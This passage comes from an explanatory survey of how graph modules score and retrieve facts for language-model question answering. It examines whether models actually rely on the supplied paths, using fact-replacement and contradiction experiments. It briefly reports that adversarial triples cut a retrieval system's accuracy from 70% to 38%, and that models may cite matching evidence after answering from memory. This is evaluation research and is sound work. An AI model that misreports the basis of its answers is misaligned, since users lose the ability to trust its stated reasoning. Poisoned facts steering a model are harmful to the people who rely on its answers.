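The Academy Award's score is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, of which 90% comes through Nolan. As with the Graph Soft Counter, the total is an exact sum, and every edge with the same relation has the same score within a step. Unlike soft counts, these relation scores depend on the question.

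The relation scores must change between steps, because "directed by" is useful only in the first. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *QueryFlow*, also use a GRU for this purpose. It proposes a new question vector, and a gate g between 0 and 1 decides how far to move towards it:

new question = old question + g × (proposed question − old question)

The program then normalizes the result. For example, if one number in the vector is 0.2, the proposal is 0.8 and g is 0.5, that number becomes 0.5 before normalization. The proposal uses a weighted average of all the entities in the graph, so facts outside the highest-scoring path can affect which path scores highest.

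### What the sparsity penalty adds

RSF-GLLM's training penalizes spreading the flow over many routes. Bandyopadhyay and Muppidi report a theoretical guarantee that this makes the soft scores converge to discrete paths. For example, a penalty on entropy, a standard measure of spread, would push the module towards a single route, because entropy is 0.69 when two routes each carry half the flow and 0.10 when one carries 98% and the other 2%.

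Concentrating the flow on one path addresses a weakness of MHGRN, whose displayed path may have only a few percent of the total attention. If nearly all the flow follows one path, printing that path leaves out very little of it. The path can still be wrong, however. When two routes support the answer equally well, the penalty also pushes the module to drop one of them, so a user would not learn about the other.

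For the example question, the printed path would look something like "Inception → directed by → Christopher Nolan → award won → Academy Award". The lay summary of *RSF-GLLM* describes such chains as "letting users verify the reasoning instead of trusting a black box". Users can check whether each fact is true and whether the chain answers the question, but they cannot tell from the chain whether the language model read the award there or already knew it.

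### Choosing one step at a time, or scoring every edge

*Stepwise Contrastive Reasoning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes SCR, a system that searches the graph step by step instead of spreading scores over it. At each step, SCR compares the question's vector with those of the current entity and its neighbours, and moves to the entity whose vector is most similar. It then adds the new entity and the relation to the question and repeats the comparison. The search stops when the current entity is the best match. In practice, SCR follows several paths at once and gives the language model up to ten of them.

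Their example question is when the champion of the 2012 World Series won again. SCR's path runs from the 2012 World Series to the San Francisco Giants and on to the 2014 World Series, with "champion" as the relation both times. But the Giants also won in 2010, and a path to the 2010 World Series would have the same two relations, so the printed path doesn't show why SCR chose 2014. The choice depends on the similarity scores, which are based on entity vectors that already mix in information from up to three edges away.

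Q-KGR, the 2024 system by Zhang and colleagues that was tested with FLAN-T5-XXL, scores every edge in the subgraph. It multiplies the edge's ordinary attention weight by a relevance score:

weight = relevance score × exp(e) / [ sum of exp(e) over all the node's edges ]

Here e is the attention score before softmax. The relevance score appears only outside the fraction, so lowering it for one edge does not increase the weights of the other edges, whereas deleting an edge from a GAT would.

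When the researchers replaced QA-GNN's node scores with these edge scores, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 points on OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA gain is well within the variation between QA-GNN's own runs. The published formula for the relevance score compares the question with the two concepts an edge connects but leaves out the relation between them, so "dog desires bone" and "dog does not desire bone" would get the same score. The Graph Soft Counter has the opposite limitation, since it uses the relation and ignores the concepts.

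Q-KGR converts the graph's vector into extra parameters for some of the language model's layers, instead of giving the model a path as text. A user can therefore inspect the edge scores but not a list of facts that the model received.

### High scores and retrieved facts

The scores do not always directly determine which facts the language model receives. RFKG-CoT multiplies the relation scores along a path to get the path's contribution to an answer's score, but it uses their average to choose which path to give the language model. Suppose two paths lead to the same answer, one with relation scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and the other with 0.55 and 0.55. RFKG-CoT chooses the first because its average is higher (0.60 against 0.55), even though the second contributed more to the answer's score (0.30 against 0.27).

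*Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a search that averages the edge scores for each relation, then follows only the relations with the highest averages. The search could skip an edge that scores 0.95 if nine other edges with the same relation score 0.1 each, because the relation's average would be only 0.185. A different relation with a single edge scoring 0.3 would rank higher.

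QueryFlow retrieves documents instead of paths, and ranks them by a sum:

document score = sum over its entities of [ log(1 + exp(s)) / number of documents that mention the entity ]

Here s is the graph module's score for an entity. A user can trace a document's rank exactly to its entities, but every term is positive, so even an irrelevant entity raises the document's score, which may give long documents an advantage. Ten entities with s = −2 that occur in no other document would together add 1.27, almost as much as the 1.31 from one such entity with s = 1.

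In each of these systems, a developer can work out why a fact or document reached the language model, but it is often only assumed that the model used it to produce the answer. *LSP-RAG* (2026), whose system scores triples, reasons that because the language model receives the selected evidence, it "grounds its reasoning on relevant multi-hop chains". However, a model can receive evidence without relying on it. The Graph Soft Counter's trace has a similar gap, since it gives no information about the text score.

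### Adding the facts

The simplest test compares a language model's answers with and without retrieved paths. The table gives SCR's results on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. Each figure is the percentage of responses that contained at least one correct answer.

| Language model | WebQSP, alone | WebQSP, with paths | CWQ, alone | CWQ, with paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
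| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.9 | 86.5 | 12.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 89.1 | 25.9 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.4 | 91.6 | 42.6 | 71.7 |

The smallest model gained over 60 points on WebQSP and came close to the largest, so what SCR retrieved must have determined many of its answers. But the prompt lists a candidate answer after each path, so a model could copy the candidates without following the paths. The scoring rule would also reward it for listing several. Qwen3-0.6B's F1 score, which penalizes wrong answers in the list, was 51.0 on WebQSP, compared with 71.7 for DeepSeek-V3. Removing the paths but keeping the candidates would show how much the paths contribute.

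### Replacing the facts

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested what happens when the facts are wrong. The experiment used 125 questions about Wikidata, six language models (two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5) and no graph module. Canedo built each set of about 50 facts from a database query known to lead to the answer, so the results concern how the models use facts, not how well a retriever finds them.

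The prompt contained the right facts in one condition and the facts for a different question in another. A strict prompt instructed the model to use only the facts provided, while a permissive one also allowed it to use its own knowledge. Scores are F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's facts | 0.005 | 0.231 |
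| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 (different wording) |

The large drops show that the models relied on the right facts for many of their answers. With the permissive prompt, the remaining score of 0.231 came almost entirely from memory. Given the wrong facts, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. So when a model already knows an answer, it can often give it without the right facts, however highly a graph module scored those facts.

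Supplying another question's facts also affected the models differently. GPT-5 scored higher with those facts (0.387) than with none (0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell to 0.027. The prompts for the two conditions were worded differently, which may account for some of these changes. But each prompt was worded the same for every model, so wording is a less likely explanation for the difference between models.

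A test that deletes facts to check an importance score should use the same prompt with and without those facts, because a change in wording can easily invalidate the comparison. In an earlier analysis, Canedo gave the model the right facts with the strict prompt in one condition, and no facts with a prompt that let it use its memory in the other. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.338 on questions that needed four steps. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the graph raised F1 by 0.147, although even that gain was uncertain because there were only 12 such questions. Canedo retracted the original finding.

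### Which of the retrieved facts mattered

In a second experiment, Canedo kept the facts on the paths to the answer, an average of 23 out of 50, and replaced the rest with facts about an unrelated subject. This changed the average F1 by only 0.003 across four models. The result was similar for questions that the models could not answer unaided.

A graph module might give high scores to dozens of retrieved facts, but this experiment suggests that most facts outside the answer path make little difference to accuracy. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers get better or worse, so those facts may still have influenced some answers. Showing users only the path is still more informative than showing everything the module retrieved.

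Asking the language model to cite its evidence is not a reliable substitute for such tests. The strict prompt required the models to list the facts they had used, and Canedo checked whether the prompt contained them. The share of listed facts that it contained fell only slightly, from 0.914 to 0.888, when unrelated facts replaced the surrounding ones. But a model can remember an answer and then cite a matching fact from the prompt. When Canedo made the models cite their evidence before answering, citation accuracy rose by 0.028 and F1 fell by 0.021.

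*KGRAG-Ex* (2025) proposes a finer test that removes single nodes, edges or parts of a path and checks whether the output changes. The paths also guide a search for documents, so a changed answer could mean either that the language model relied on the removed fact or that the search returned different documents. Keeping the documents fixed would distinguish these explanations.

The choice of accuracy measure also matters. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) describes a study by Ahmad and Khan in which removing graph retrieval left word-overlap scores about as high as before, although the answers no longer had traceable evidence. These scores compare an answer's wording with a reference text, and a model can produce similar wording from memory.

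### Removing false facts

*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that writes its own knowledge base and then retrieves facts from it. Removing facts judged not to match their sources slightly improved accuracy on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. The false facts had mostly acted as noise, unlike in the scrambled-graph experiment, where a trained policy found false facts that still helped MHGRN. But nobody searched for helpful false facts in this system, so some may still exist.

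### Contradicting the facts

Changing a fact so that it contradicts a language model's memory can show whether the model answers from the supplied text or from memory. Deleting the fact cannot show this when both sources agree. *FIDES* (2026) changes facts in text passages. For 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, GPT-4 replaced the answer in the passage with a false one, and people checked that the result was still plausible. Because the passage is fixed, a failure to give the new answer is due to the language model and not the retriever.

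Models do not always follow the changed text. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites earlier work in which even leading models frequently ignored retrieved passages that conflicted with what they had learned. But false graph facts can have a large effect. Canedo cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on RoG, a system that gives a language model paths from a knowledge graph. Adversarial triples lowered RoG's F1 score from 70% to 38%.

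*When to Trust* (2026) uses a milder intervention. It tells the language model to assume its previous answer was wrong, either because the retrieved paths were poor or because it used them badly, and collects the new answers. This may help estimate how certain the model is, but it is a weak test of whether the model used the paths, because a model that answered from memory might also change its answer when told it was wrong.

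Systems like Q-KGR pass the language model a vector instead of text, so there is no sentence to edit. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) suggests comparing such systems with one that receives a trained vector containing no information about the graph's structure. If both do equally well, the extra trained parameters may explain the improvement, and the edge scores would explain little about the answers.

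A tester could edit RSF-GLLM's printed path, for example by replacing "Academy Award" with an award that Nolan has never won. If the language model named the new award, it would be following the path. If it still answered "Academy Award", it would be relying on memory, at least when the path and its memory conflict. It might still rely on the path when the path is correct, so the test should also include questions about obscure or newly invented entities, which the model has no memory of.
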